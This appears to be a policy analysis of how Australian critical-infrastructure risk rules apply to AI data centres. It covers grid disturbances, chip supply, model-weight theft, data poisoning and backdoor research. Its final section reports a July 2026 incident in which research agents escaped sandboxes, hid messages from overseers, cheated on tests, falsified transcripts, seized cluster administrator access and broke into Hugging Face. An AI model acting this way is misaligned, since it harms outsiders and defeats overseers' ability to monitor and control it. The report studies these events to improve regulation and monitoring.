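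How much the public would suffer depends on how easily users could switch to another provider. Good Ancestors suggested that in the medium term, recovery from a major AI outage could take weeks to months, with no ready substitutes. That may be too pessimistic, because several companies sell broadly comparable models and a bank can arrange in advance to use a second one. But if a large provider failed, its customers would all turn at once to the remaining providers, which might not have enough chips to serve them.

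The definition of relevant impact does not distinguish between training and hosting, because the asset is unavailable in both cases. The difference can only be taken into account when deciding what counts as an "unmanageable period", which the rules leave undefined. A week-long outage might be manageable in a hall that only trains models, while an hour might be too long in one that supports hospital diagnosis. NEXTDC would therefore need to find out what each tenant was doing and record it in the program's account of the site's operational context.

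### Dependence on a few chip makers

The US company Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced AI chips that Nvidia and its rivals sell. A war over Taiwan, an earthquake there or a change in US export rules could cut off deliveries to Australia for a long time.

The rules cover this hazard, because their definition of a supply chain hazard includes "over-reliance on particular suppliers". Section 10 also requires operators to reduce the risk of disruption from a supply chain problem, the risks arising from major suppliers, and the risk of failure or lowered capacity elsewhere in the chain. A chip maker may not be a "major supplier", because the rules reserve that term for vendors with significant influence over the *security* of the asset, and a company that merely runs short of stock may not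 have that influence. The broader requirement to reduce the risk of disruption would still apply.

A chip shortage would harm the asset slowly. Chips already in the racks would keep working, so the first effects would be delayed expansion and a lack of spares. These would be commercial problems until enough chips had failed to slow the site noticeably. At a campus still waiting for its first chips, a shortage would be serious for the developer but would not interrupt any existing service.

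The rules do not say how many spares to hold or how many suppliers are enough. An operator must consider whether its program lists its major suppliers, and the duty to map supply chains in the enhanced rules does not extend to data centres. If OpenAI bought the chips for its own hall, NEXTDC could do little except ask about spares and replacement plans. OpenAI could keep a reserve or adapt its software to run on a second company's chips, but the second company might well depend on the same Taiwanese factories. NEXTDC's own supply chain is a more practical subject for its program, since it would buy the transformers, chillers and generators. (A supplier that tampered with chips to reach a model would create a different hazard, closer to the theft of model weights.)

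### Large loads that leave the grid together

Data centres protect their computers from power faults by switching to batteries and, if necessary, generators. They then stop drawing power from the grid. If many sites switch at once, the grid suddenly has more power than its customers are using, and its frequency and voltage rise.

On 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, which has an unusually dense cluster of data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the grid, investigated. According to its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, automatic equipment tried three times from each end to put the line back into service. As a result, the voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds, to between 25% and 40% of normal. Each dip lasted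 less than a tenth of a second.

The grid's equipment cleared each fault properly without disconnecting any data centres; the data centres that dropped off disconnected themselves. Some had a control system that counts voltage dips and, typically after three in a minute, moves the site to backup power until someone switches it back by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) puts the total loss at about 1,500 MW, from about 60 connections that had each been drawing between 2 and 85 MW.

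Grid frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz, too little to cause concern, and operators brought the voltage back down. Later events have been larger. In February 2025 the same area lost about 1,500 MW, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* cites NERC's chief engineer for a figure of 1,800 MW. On 22 July 2026 a mechanical failure took another line out of service, and 2,970 MW of data centres switched to backup power. This pushed the voltage up, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The net fall was about 3,800 MW, the largest in PJM's history. PJM's operators restored the balance within nine minutes by cutting generation, and the grid suffered no significant damage to reliability.

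None of these accounts attributes the trouble to AI in particular, and a cluster of ordinary data centres can cause it too. AI adds to it in two ways. First, three campuses as large as S7 could drop more load than the whole Virginia cluster did in 2024, on an Australian grid much smaller than PJM's. Second, a site's power use can swing sharply during normal training, because thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warned of "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", too fast for operators to respond.

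American regulators began with advice that NERC could not penalise grid companies for ignoring. In May 2026, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) set out seven "essential actions" for these companies, after a survey had found that they generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads such as data centres. NERC asked them, among other things, to find out whether a site would train AI models, obtain its protection settings, and study the effect of many sites disconnecting from the grid at once. It also recommended a new review if an owner converted an ordinary data centre to AI training.

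The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered it to file binding standards by 31 December. FERC issued the order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), six days before the July event. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) described three draft standards that would make data centre owners supply technical data, follow the grid operator's instructions, record disturbances and coordinate their protection settings. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that the drafts passed their final industry ballot in October with a threshold of 50 MW. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November.

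The first standards omit the most direct remedy, a "ride-through" requirement that data centres stay connected during brief faults. PJM expects NERC to add one in 2027. The threshold may also miss part of the problem, because some of the connections lost in 2024 were drawing only 2 MW.

Australia's baseline rules barely cover this hazard. It does not fit any of the four groups, because nobody has attacked the site, no supplier has failed and the backup equipment has worked as intended. If S7 switched to its generators, its computers would keep running, and the harm from the surge would fall on a different asset, the electricity network. A program written to protect S7 from power faults could increase the danger to the network, because the safest setting for a data centre is often to disconnect early and reconnect late.

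The closest provision is section 7(2)(b), under which NEXTDC would have to consider whether its program described interdependencies with other critical infrastructure assets. It could write that a sudden drop in the campus's demand might destabilise the Sydney network, without changing its equipment. A lawyer might argue for a stronger duty because "relevant impact" includes indirect effects and a blackout would cut off S7's own supply. But NEXTDC could reasonably answer that the hundreds of generators on site would keep S7 running.

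The network company has a clearer reason to act, because critical electricity assets also need risk management programs and a customer that disconnects without warning threatens the network's own reliability. It could set conditions under electricity law when S7 connects. NEXTDC could meet many of them by changing the settings on its backup systems, which a landlord normally controls. It would need OpenAI's help to smooth the swings in power demand within a training run, since only the developer can change how the computation runs on the chips.

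## Stolen or tampered model weights

Fires and grid faults stop a data centre working, but someone who wants to steal or secretly corrupt a model would usually prefer the site to run normally, because an outage brings people to investigate. Theft fits the hazard groups in the baseline rules fairly well, but the cyber controls those rules require are much too weak for the attackers most likely to try it. Tampering is harder to classify, because an attacker can corrupt a model before it reaches the data centre.

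### Why one copy is enough

Training a frontier model from scratch takes thousands of chips, a huge store of text and considerable unpublished know-how. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. The weights are the result of that work. To run the model, a thief who has them needs only some chips and the model's architecture, which is the structure of the calculation that uses the weights. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them. Running the model is also cheap, at an estimated cost of under half a US cent for about 750 words.

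Stolen model weights, like stolen hospital records, cannot be recalled, but the records only describe patients, while the weights are a working product. The thief can run the model without any company monitoring its use, and the developer cannot update, restrict or switch off a copy on someone else's machines. RAND knew of one leading model, and possibly a second, that had already leaked and could not be recalled. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

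The files are large, but their size doesn't prevent theft. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. A campus the size of S7 would normally send out far more data than that, so the transfer might not stand out. A thief inside the building could use a portable drive.

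Defenders can slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave. If the equipment around the weights let out only 1 megabit per second, copying them would take about 185 days. A model's answers are mostly text and need little bandwidth, although a busy public service would need more than 1 megabit per second. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about such limits, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

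Every extra copy of the weights is another target. A second copy in another city protects a developer from losing months of training in a fire, but a less secure copy is on RAND's list of weaknesses. An operator should therefore plan backups and security together. Some copies may be outside data centres. Developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, so a program for S7 could not protect those copies.

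A rival can also steal the methods behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identified 44 ways to do this and noted that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some methods away. A data centre's risk management program can do little about conversations, but it can do more to protect weights, because a developer can gather them in one place and guard them.

### Where theft fits in the rules

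Theft of model weights fits most naturally in the cyber hazard group. The group covers a person, "whether authorised or not", who improperly accesses information related to the asset, such as a foreign hacker or an engineer who misuses a valid password. The Act's definition of "access to computer data" supports this reading because it includes copying the data to another computer or storage device, according to the compilation that the Australian Government (2026) published in June.

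The personnel group is a weaker fit for a dishonest engineer who copies model weights. Its definition describes a critical worker who compromises the asset's proper function or causes it significant damage, and copying a file does neither. That may not matter much, because section 9 of the rules also requires operators to reduce the risks from malicious or negligent employees and contractors in general.

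A more serious problem is that a critical worker has to work for the responsible entity. If NEXTDC were the responsible entity for S7, OpenAI's engineers would not normally be its employees or contractors. NEXTDC would have to assess its own technicians and guards before giving them access to critical components, but OpenAI would choose the checks for its engineers, who have the easiest access to the weights. Section 11 also allows only critical workers and accompanied visitors to reach physical critical components. If NEXTDC classed the servers in OpenAI's hall as critical components, OpenAI's engineers would apparently need an escort to reach them. The drafters seem to have assumed that an operator would run its equipment with its own staff.

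Some weight thefts belong in other hazard groups. A chip supplier with hidden access to the hardware would be a supply chain hazard, and section 10 covers the misuse of privileged access and threats to intellectual property within supply chains. A burglar would be a physical hazard. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery, blackmail, placing a spy in a job and an armed break-in. Strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another, so a program would need to address weight theft under several hazard groups.

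The relevant impact is easier to establish, because section 8G covers the confidentiality of any information stored in the asset, whether or not it is business critical data. Doubts about whether weights meet that definition affect whether the Act covers a site, but not which hazards a covered site must consider. An operator's argument that a file of numbers isn't "information" would seem weak when a company keeps that file secret because of what a rival could do with it.

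Theft counts as a relevant impact, but the rules capture only part of the harm. If a criminal group used a stolen model to attack hospitals, an operator assessing the risk to its data centre would count the loss of confidentiality but not the attacks. It could also do little under the duty to mitigate. An operator can restore a service from another site after a flood, but a developer can't get a stolen model back, so nearly all the useful work has to come before the theft. Afterwards, the developer can still change its passwords, look for the weakness and warn the government.

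### Data poisoning and backdoors

An attacker might want to change a model rather than copy it. They could break into the data centre and edit the weights directly, or use data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in the model's training text. The aim is often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Testers who don't know the trigger will probably see only normal behaviour.

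*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described deceptive models whose backdoors persisted through safety training. The researchers found that larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor. They did not insert the backdoors during pretraining, the long first stage of training, so the paper did not show how much of the training text an attacker would need to control. Earlier experiments had assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

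Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained an extract from an ordinary document, then the trigger, then several hundred random word fragments. They intended a poisoned model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

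A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this had no clear effect on the result. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The team found a similar pattern with other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German. In another experiment, they fine-tuned an existing model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it would answer harmful requests if the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, because the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones.

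These results make poisoning look much more practical, since many people could put 250 pages on the web. But the largest model in the study had less than a seventieth as many weights as the trillion-weight model in the copying example, and the backdoors produced fairly simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that makes a model safe and useful. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. An attacker also has to get the pages past the developer's filters. The study is good evidence that size alone does not protect a model, but it did not demonstrate a complete attack on a frontier model.

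There is also no reliable defence yet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls detecting such material an open research problem. The draft standard, published in March, would require all outside data to stay in an isolated area until it had passed automated checks and human review. Nobody could read all of a frontier model's training text, so the human review would have to be selective.

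### Whether a tampered model harms the asset

If an intruder broke into the computers at S7 and edited a model's weights, the cyber group would fairly clearly apply, because the Act treats unauthorised modification of computer data as a cyber security incident. The developer could detect the change by comparing the file with a trusted copy.

Suppose instead that the attacker published 250 web pages a year before OpenAI trained the model. The attacker never touches S7. OpenAI's software collects the pages, the chips perform exactly the calculations OpenAI ordered, and the finished file matches every trusted copy because the file and the copies all contain the same backdoor.

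The supply chain group is probably the closest fit, because its definition includes malicious outsiders who exploit the supply chain. Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data as a supply, comparable to hardware components, since both can carry an attack from further up the chain. The comparison works reasonably well if OpenAI runs the site. If NEXTDC is the responsible entity, the data belongs to its customer's supply chain, and NEXTDC doesn't buy or see it.

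Relevant impact is a bigger obstacle to including poisoning. Integrity is one of the four things that section 8G protects, but the section refers to the integrity *of the asset*. For confidentiality, it also covers information stored in the asset, and Parliament could have extended integrity in the same way but did not. This weakens the usual argument for including poisoning, which is that a backdoor damages the model's integrity. On that wording, a corrupted model in a tenant's hall is corrupted content inside a sound asset, much like a false entry in a customer's database.

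There are two decent replies. First, the Act's definition of "asset" includes computer programs and computer data, so the model might be part of the asset rather than something stored there. Second, if a site exists to host a model, a hidden trigger that turns the answers into gibberish makes the service less reliable, whatever the effect on its integrity. Both replies are stronger for a developer that runs its own hosting site than for a landlord that supplies a building and power. They are weakest for a site that only trains models, because the model may not cause damage until it has left the site.

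Global Shield Australia avoided much of this difficulty by treating poisoning and backdoors as hazards for the companies that provide models, separately from data centre security. It wanted the Act to cover important models in their own right. If the model were the asset, a backdoor would clearly harm its integrity.

The minister may already be able to do this through the general power to add critical assets. The model would have to relate to one of the Act's sectors, and the Act would generally still not apply to copies outside Australia. The rules would also have to name the responsible entity. The developer would be the sensible choice, because OpenAI, unlike NEXTDC, can inspect the training text and test for triggers. Until detection improves, however, a developer could do everything reasonably practicable and still miss a backdoor.

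### Required controls and likely attackers

For cyber hazards, the rules require the operator to follow one of five listed frameworks or an equivalent, but no part of this requirement is about model weights. One option is level one of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), which the agency last updated in November 2023.

Level one is meant to stop attackers who use widely available tools and look for "any victim rather than a specific victim". An organisation at this level installs security updates promptly, limits administrators' accounts, keeps backups and requires a second proof of identity for important online services. It also blocks Microsoft Office macros (small programs inside documents) that come from the internet. These precautions suit an office, but level one applies one of the most useful measures, a rule that only approved software may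 run, to workstations and not to the servers where a developer keeps most of its weights.

The Australian Signals Directorate warned that even level three, the model's highest, will not stop attackers who are willing to invest enough time, money and effort in a target. A foreign intelligence service that wanted a frontier model would fit that description.

RAND built its five security levels around the attacker, which makes the gap easier to see.

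| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, a log of every sensitive interaction |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them |
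| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, limits on output built into the hardware |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

The Australian and RAND scales don't match exactly, but the attackers described at Essential Eight level one resemble those at RAND's level one and perhaps some at level two. Leading state-backed groups are two or three levels higher. Software updates do little against these groups, because they probably know of several flaws that the software's makers haven't discovered.

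The other listed frameworks don't clearly close the gap. The version of the rules in the Federal Register of Legislation requires only the first level of two of them and sets no level for ISO/IEC 27001 or the NIST framework. The NIST framework lets each organisation define its own needs, and RAND warned that organisations can then reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. Depending on how careful they are, developers could use that freedom to protect their weights very well or to do very little.

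So the category covers theft adequately, but the control is too weak. This problem also exists outside Australia and AI. RAND concluded from a US intelligence assessment that the requirements and resources for critical infrastructure were not enough to keep foreign states out consistently.

However, an operator that stopped at level one would not necessarily have complied with the law. Section 8 of the rules requires operators both to follow a framework and to minimise or eliminate the material risk of cyber hazards so far as reasonably practicable. The Act imposes a duty similar to the second. The minister could have declared that following a framework was enough, but did not. On the text, the framework is therefore a minimum. The Australian Signals Directorate also describes the Essential Eight as a minimum, and tells organisations to consider how desirable a target they are.

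NEXTDC or OpenAI could answer that the minister had to consider cost and proportionality when making the rules, so the listed frameworks show what the government thinks is reasonable. This is the weaker legal argument, but it may influence enforcement in practice, because an inspector can check whether a company has reached level one. To enforce the general duty, the inspector would have to say what else the company should have done, and the rules contain no benchmark for protecting weights.

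If the department found a program too weak, it could try to order a change. A program that left a frontier model open to a foreign intelligence service could well have a "serious deficiency", because that term covers material risks to national security. The company could not reply that theft was outside its program, because theft harms the confidentiality of information in the asset.

The general duty still has limits. In 2024 RAND judged that level five was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Its experts also disagreed about what the upper levels require. Some thought the level three measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. This suggests that a developer running its own site could reasonably be expected to reach about level three, with some level four measures for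 its most capable models.

A landlord such as NEXTDC, by contrast, would probably apply its chosen framework to its own systems, such as door locks and cooling controls, and not to computers on which it has no account. It could comply fully without changing anything on the machines that hold the weights. It does control the building, however, and the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for entrances that stop one person following another through a door, and for shielding against the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft, wants developers to be able to reach level five by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

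The draft warns that operators cannot add such features at short notice. S7 is on hold, so NEXTDC could still include them in the design. But the Act would not require a program until the campus became a critical infrastructure asset. The company would then have 18 months to meet a cyber framework, and by that stage the walls would probably be up.

OpenAI could not offer a public service at level five, even in a suitable building. The draft standard covers training and internal use on a network with no outside connection, but a hosted model must receive questions from its users. A developer could train its most sensitive models in isolation and accept a lower level of protection for those it sells.

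The minister could raise the minimum without a new hazard category. The Act allows the rules to adopt further documents as standards, after at least 28 days of consultation and a period in which either house of Parliament can reject the change. RAND's levels are a poor candidate for now, since RAND did not intend them as a compliance regime and the draft standard is only at version 0.1. Requiring Essential Eight level three would be quicker, but much of the effort would go into securing office computers. A short rule for sites that hold frontier weights might do more good. It could require the operator to know where every copy is, limit who can reach each one and cap how fast data can leave. If the responsible entity is a landlord, the rule would also have to bind the tenant.

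## AI agents that act outside their operator's control

The hazard groups describe thieves and saboteurs reasonably well, because these are people. Loss of control needs no attacker, because the model itself causes the harm. An operator could have dismissed this risk as speculative until July 2026, when OpenAI lost control of agents running on its research computers and they broke into another company's systems. If those computers had been a covered asset in Australia, the baseline rules would probably have required OpenAI to plan for the damage to its own systems, although none of the hazard definitions describes anything like this incident. The rules would have required much less to protect the other company.

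### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws in software. Developers run such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI had turned some safeguards off to see what the models could do without them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the public internet. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in a version with full safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

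Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks, and many looked for a way to cheat. They also found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks mentioned in those messages.

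In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed much of what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company’s servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and copied some private data and code.

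Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. The agents do not seem to have been seeking money or trying to cause damage. Many had already obtained a correct answer illegitimately, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scoring software would check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in gained them nothing. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway, while others declined to take part.

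On 19 July agents in a separate test gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. According to OpenAI, the agents obtained credentials for other internal services and used them to create public entry points that could have exposed a small part of its research systems to the internet. A security alert that day led OpenAI to the agents, and on 20 July it connected them to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI said that customer data and products were unaffected.

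The evidence for the two halves of the incident is uneven. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though they said they had disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. Their investigation did not cover the events of 19 July, so the evidence for that half comes from OpenAI's own account.

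### Damage to OpenAI's own systems

If the research computers had stood in a covered data centre in Australia that OpenAI owned and ran, OpenAI would have been the responsible entity, and harm to the asset would be easy to show. Agents with administrator access could change how the cluster worked, which affected its integrity. They obtained credentials, which affected the confidentiality of stored information. On 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, heavy agent activity also put the internal software service out of action, which affected availability.

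Section 8G of the Act sets no minimum size for a relevant impact, so OpenAI could not rule one out by answering that its customers noticed nothing. That answer does bear on how serious the damage was, which matters when the company decides whether the risk is material. Manipulation of a critical component is automatically a material risk, even if accidental, but the company decides which components are critical. If it listed only those whose failure would interrupt ChatGPT, it might leave out the research cluster. That omission would be hard to defend at a site used mainly for training and research.

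The agents are harder to assign to a hazard group. The cyber definition refers to a person, "whether authorised or not", who improperly accesses or misuses systems related to the asset, and it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a "person". OpenAI's authorisation for the agents to run on its computers does not exclude them, because the definition covers misuse by people who have some access, and permission to use one part of a system is not permission to take over the rest.

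Software is not a person in Australian law. The Act's list of entities runs from individuals and companies to trusts and superannuation funds, with no place for a computer program. An operator could look for a person behind the agent, but the candidates are poor. The engineer who started the test had permission to start it and did not tell the agents to take over the cluster. OpenAI is a person in the legal sense, but it can hardly gain unauthorised control of its own computers. Running the test with too little isolation may have been careless, though "misuse" is an odd word for it. (A customer who directs a hosted model to attack someone is an easier case, because the customer is a person.)

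The better argument is that the definition only gives examples, so it can also cover software that takes over an administrator's powers, which is a cyber security problem in the ordinary sense. A court could well accept this, but a compliance officer who read the definition line by line would not find a description of what happened.

The other groups fit agents less well. An agent cannot be a critical worker, because the term covers only individuals. Under section 9 of the rules, OpenAI would have to assess whether a critical worker was suitable before giving that person access to critical components. It could give an agent the same access without an equivalent assessment, even if thousands of copies used it at once.

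The personnel group might apply to the people supervising the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in the same kind of test. The on-call team advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI later acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. But an error of judgement is not necessarily negligence, and better supervision would address only part of the hazard.

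Part of the incident was arguably a supply chain hazard. The agents exploited unknown flaws in another company's software and planted a tampered file under a trusted name, although OpenAI found no sign that any of its systems had run the file. The definition of a supply chain hazard refers to "malicious people", but the duty in section 10 is wider. It requires the operator to reduce the risk of unauthorised interference with the supply chain, and does not specify who or what interferes. The duty would cover the tampered file but not the rest of the agents' activity.

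The general duty in section 7 should cover cases the definitions miss, because it does not require a person, malice or negligence. A group of agents taking control of a research cluster can harm the asset, so it is a hazard in the ordinary sense of the word. Section 30AH of the Act imposes an equally broad duty to identify hazards.

The rules do not specify how an operator should deal with AI agents that act outside its control. They do not require an operator to test whether agents can escape a sandbox, to monitor agents' reasoning, or to decide in advance who may stop a test. An operator could meet level one of the Essential Eight and still let agents communicate with one another unobserved, because that level is designed to protect against outside attackers who use common tools.

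OpenAI's changes after the incident suggest what such controls could look like. The company introduced stricter isolation and now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning in all training and evaluation runs where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate deserves some caution because it is the company's own and OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring.

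Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues evaluated agent transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to hide cheating from the scoring software, but the same technique could mislead a human investigator. A good program would therefore keep logs where the agents could not alter them.

These measures affect what counts as reasonably practicable. A developer that runs its own site could not easily argue that nobody can monitor or isolate its agents, because OpenAI has publicly committed to doing both. A landlord such as NEXTDC could make that argument. If it were the responsible entity for a hall that OpenAI rented, it could not see the agents' messages or stop one test without cutting power to many others. Under the proposed duties for relevant operators, OpenAI would have to warn NEXTDC of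 events that could materially affect the asset, but it could not do so until its own staff understood what was happening.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The same four questions give a much weaker result for the attack on Hugging Face. The cyber definition covers systems "about or related to" the critical infrastructure asset, which in this example is OpenAI's data centre. Hugging Face suffered the loss of confidentiality and integrity, but its servers were not part of that asset and did not help to run it. If Hugging Face had operated a covered asset in Australia, the break-in would have been an ordinary cyber hazard under its own program, because from its side the attackers were no different from other intruders.

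Section 8G's definition of "relevant impact" includes indirect impacts, but it is hard to read it as covering an operator's own response to a scandal. After the incident, OpenAI shut down the research models involved and temporarily paused a kind of training on its newest models, which left computers unavailable for their planned work. A lawyer might call this an indirect impact of the break-in, but OpenAI chose to do it. If such choices counted, almost any harm to outsiders would fall under the Act, even though the definition mentions only the asset and its information.

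In practice, the two halves overlap more than this suggests. The agents had to break through controls on OpenAI's own systems to reach the internet. A program that properly addressed the risk to those systems would have included stronger isolation and earlier detection. Either might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, so the duty to protect the asset might also have protected an outsider, though only incidentally.

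That accident cannot be relied on, because many agents are given internet access for their tasks. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, the agents had open internet access and no explicit instructions about how they could use it. OpenAI reported that the institute found GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions. In one, the model used a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed, and it registered accounts with outside companies. An agent could do this, or something much worse, from a data centre whose own systems were working properly. The site's program could do little about the harm, even if the developer could have prevented it with a few clear restrictions.

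On the fourth question, OpenAI could act on the hazard, and later did, but Part 2A of the Act does not clearly require it to do so to protect Hugging Face. Laws that regulate AI developers directly, such as those in California and the European Union, are better suited to this kind of harm.

### Whether operators would recognise the hazard

On the first of two readings of the rules, the law already covers loss of control inside the site, because the lists are open-ended and the general duty applies to every material risk to the asset, including severe but unlikely ones. Since July 2026, operators have no longer been able to say that loss of control has never happened. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expected many other companies' models to reach similar abilities soon.

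On the second reading, which is close to Global Shield Australia's argument, the wording makes little difference if the people who write risk management programs do not recognise the hazard. They may treat an AI agent like a billing system, as software that either works or breaks. The rules do not prompt them to consider what the software might do if it could not finish its task.

OpenAI's own record gives this second reading some support. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. The alert followed on 27 June. The outage of 4 July then led responders to evidence that agents had gained administrator control of the software service. OpenAI removed the access and fixed the flaw it had found, but the leaders handling the response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. The tests resumed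 on 7 July, and within a day agents had built a new message board. If one of the world's best-informed AI companies could treat these signs as a conventional security problem, an ordinary data centre operator could easily do the same.

But the example does not show that guidance would have solved the problem. OpenAI employed specialists in loss of control and already knew the hazard existed. The people who had seen the warning signs and the people who could stop the tests did not combine what they knew. Guidance that only added "loss of control" to a list of hazards would not have changed that, but a requirement to name who investigates unexplained agent behaviour and who can halt the work might have.

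The text better supports the first reading where the harm is to the asset. An operator that ran capable agents and left the hazard out of its program would take a real legal risk. The second reading better predicts what many operators will do, especially landlords and companies that buy AI systems from someone else. An inspector would also find it awkward to prosecute an omission under the general duty alone.

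### Measure 5 and incident reporting

The government has proposed to deal with uncontrolled AI systems in a different part of the Act, Part 2B, which requires responsible entities to report cyber security incidents. They must report within 12 hours of becoming aware of an incident with a significant impact on the asset's availability, and within 72 hours for other incidents that have, or are likely to have, a relevant impact. Measure 5 in the Department of Home Affairs' July 2026 consultation paper would change the definition of "cyber security incident", which determines whether an event can be reportable.

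Section 12M currently defines a cyber security incident as acts, events or circumstances involving unauthorised access to computer data or programs, unauthorised modification of them, or unauthorised impairment of computers or communications. Under section 12N, access by a person is unauthorised if that person "is not entitled to cause" it. This covers anonymous hackers, because the person does not have to be identifiable, but there must still be a person.

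This gap is wider than the one in the hazard rules. The cyber hazard definition *includes* cases where a person misuses a system, which leaves room for other cases. But "unauthorised access, modification or impairment" has the meaning given in section 12N, which covers only what a person causes. OpenAI could have argued that the events of 19 July involved no cyber security incident to report, because the agents were not persons and the company was entitled to use its own cluster. That argument sounds perverse when agents had taken administrator control, but the text gives it some support.

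That argument would not work for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI is a legal person, its agents gained the access, and it had no right to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but that would not help OpenAI because section 12N does not mention intention. OpenAI might argue that it did not *cause* the access because its agents acted against its wishes, but that seems a weak defence for the company that built and ran them.

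Measure 5 has two parts. The first would make clear that access, modification or impairment can be unauthorised even if it happens through an automated system, a software agent or an AI tool. The second would cover systems that the operator has authorised but that are "compromised, manipulated or materially uncontrolled", if they cause cyber security harm to the asset or to a connected system. The department describes these as cases where the system has permission to operate but its harmful conduct is "not authorised in substance", which is a good description of what happened on 19 July.

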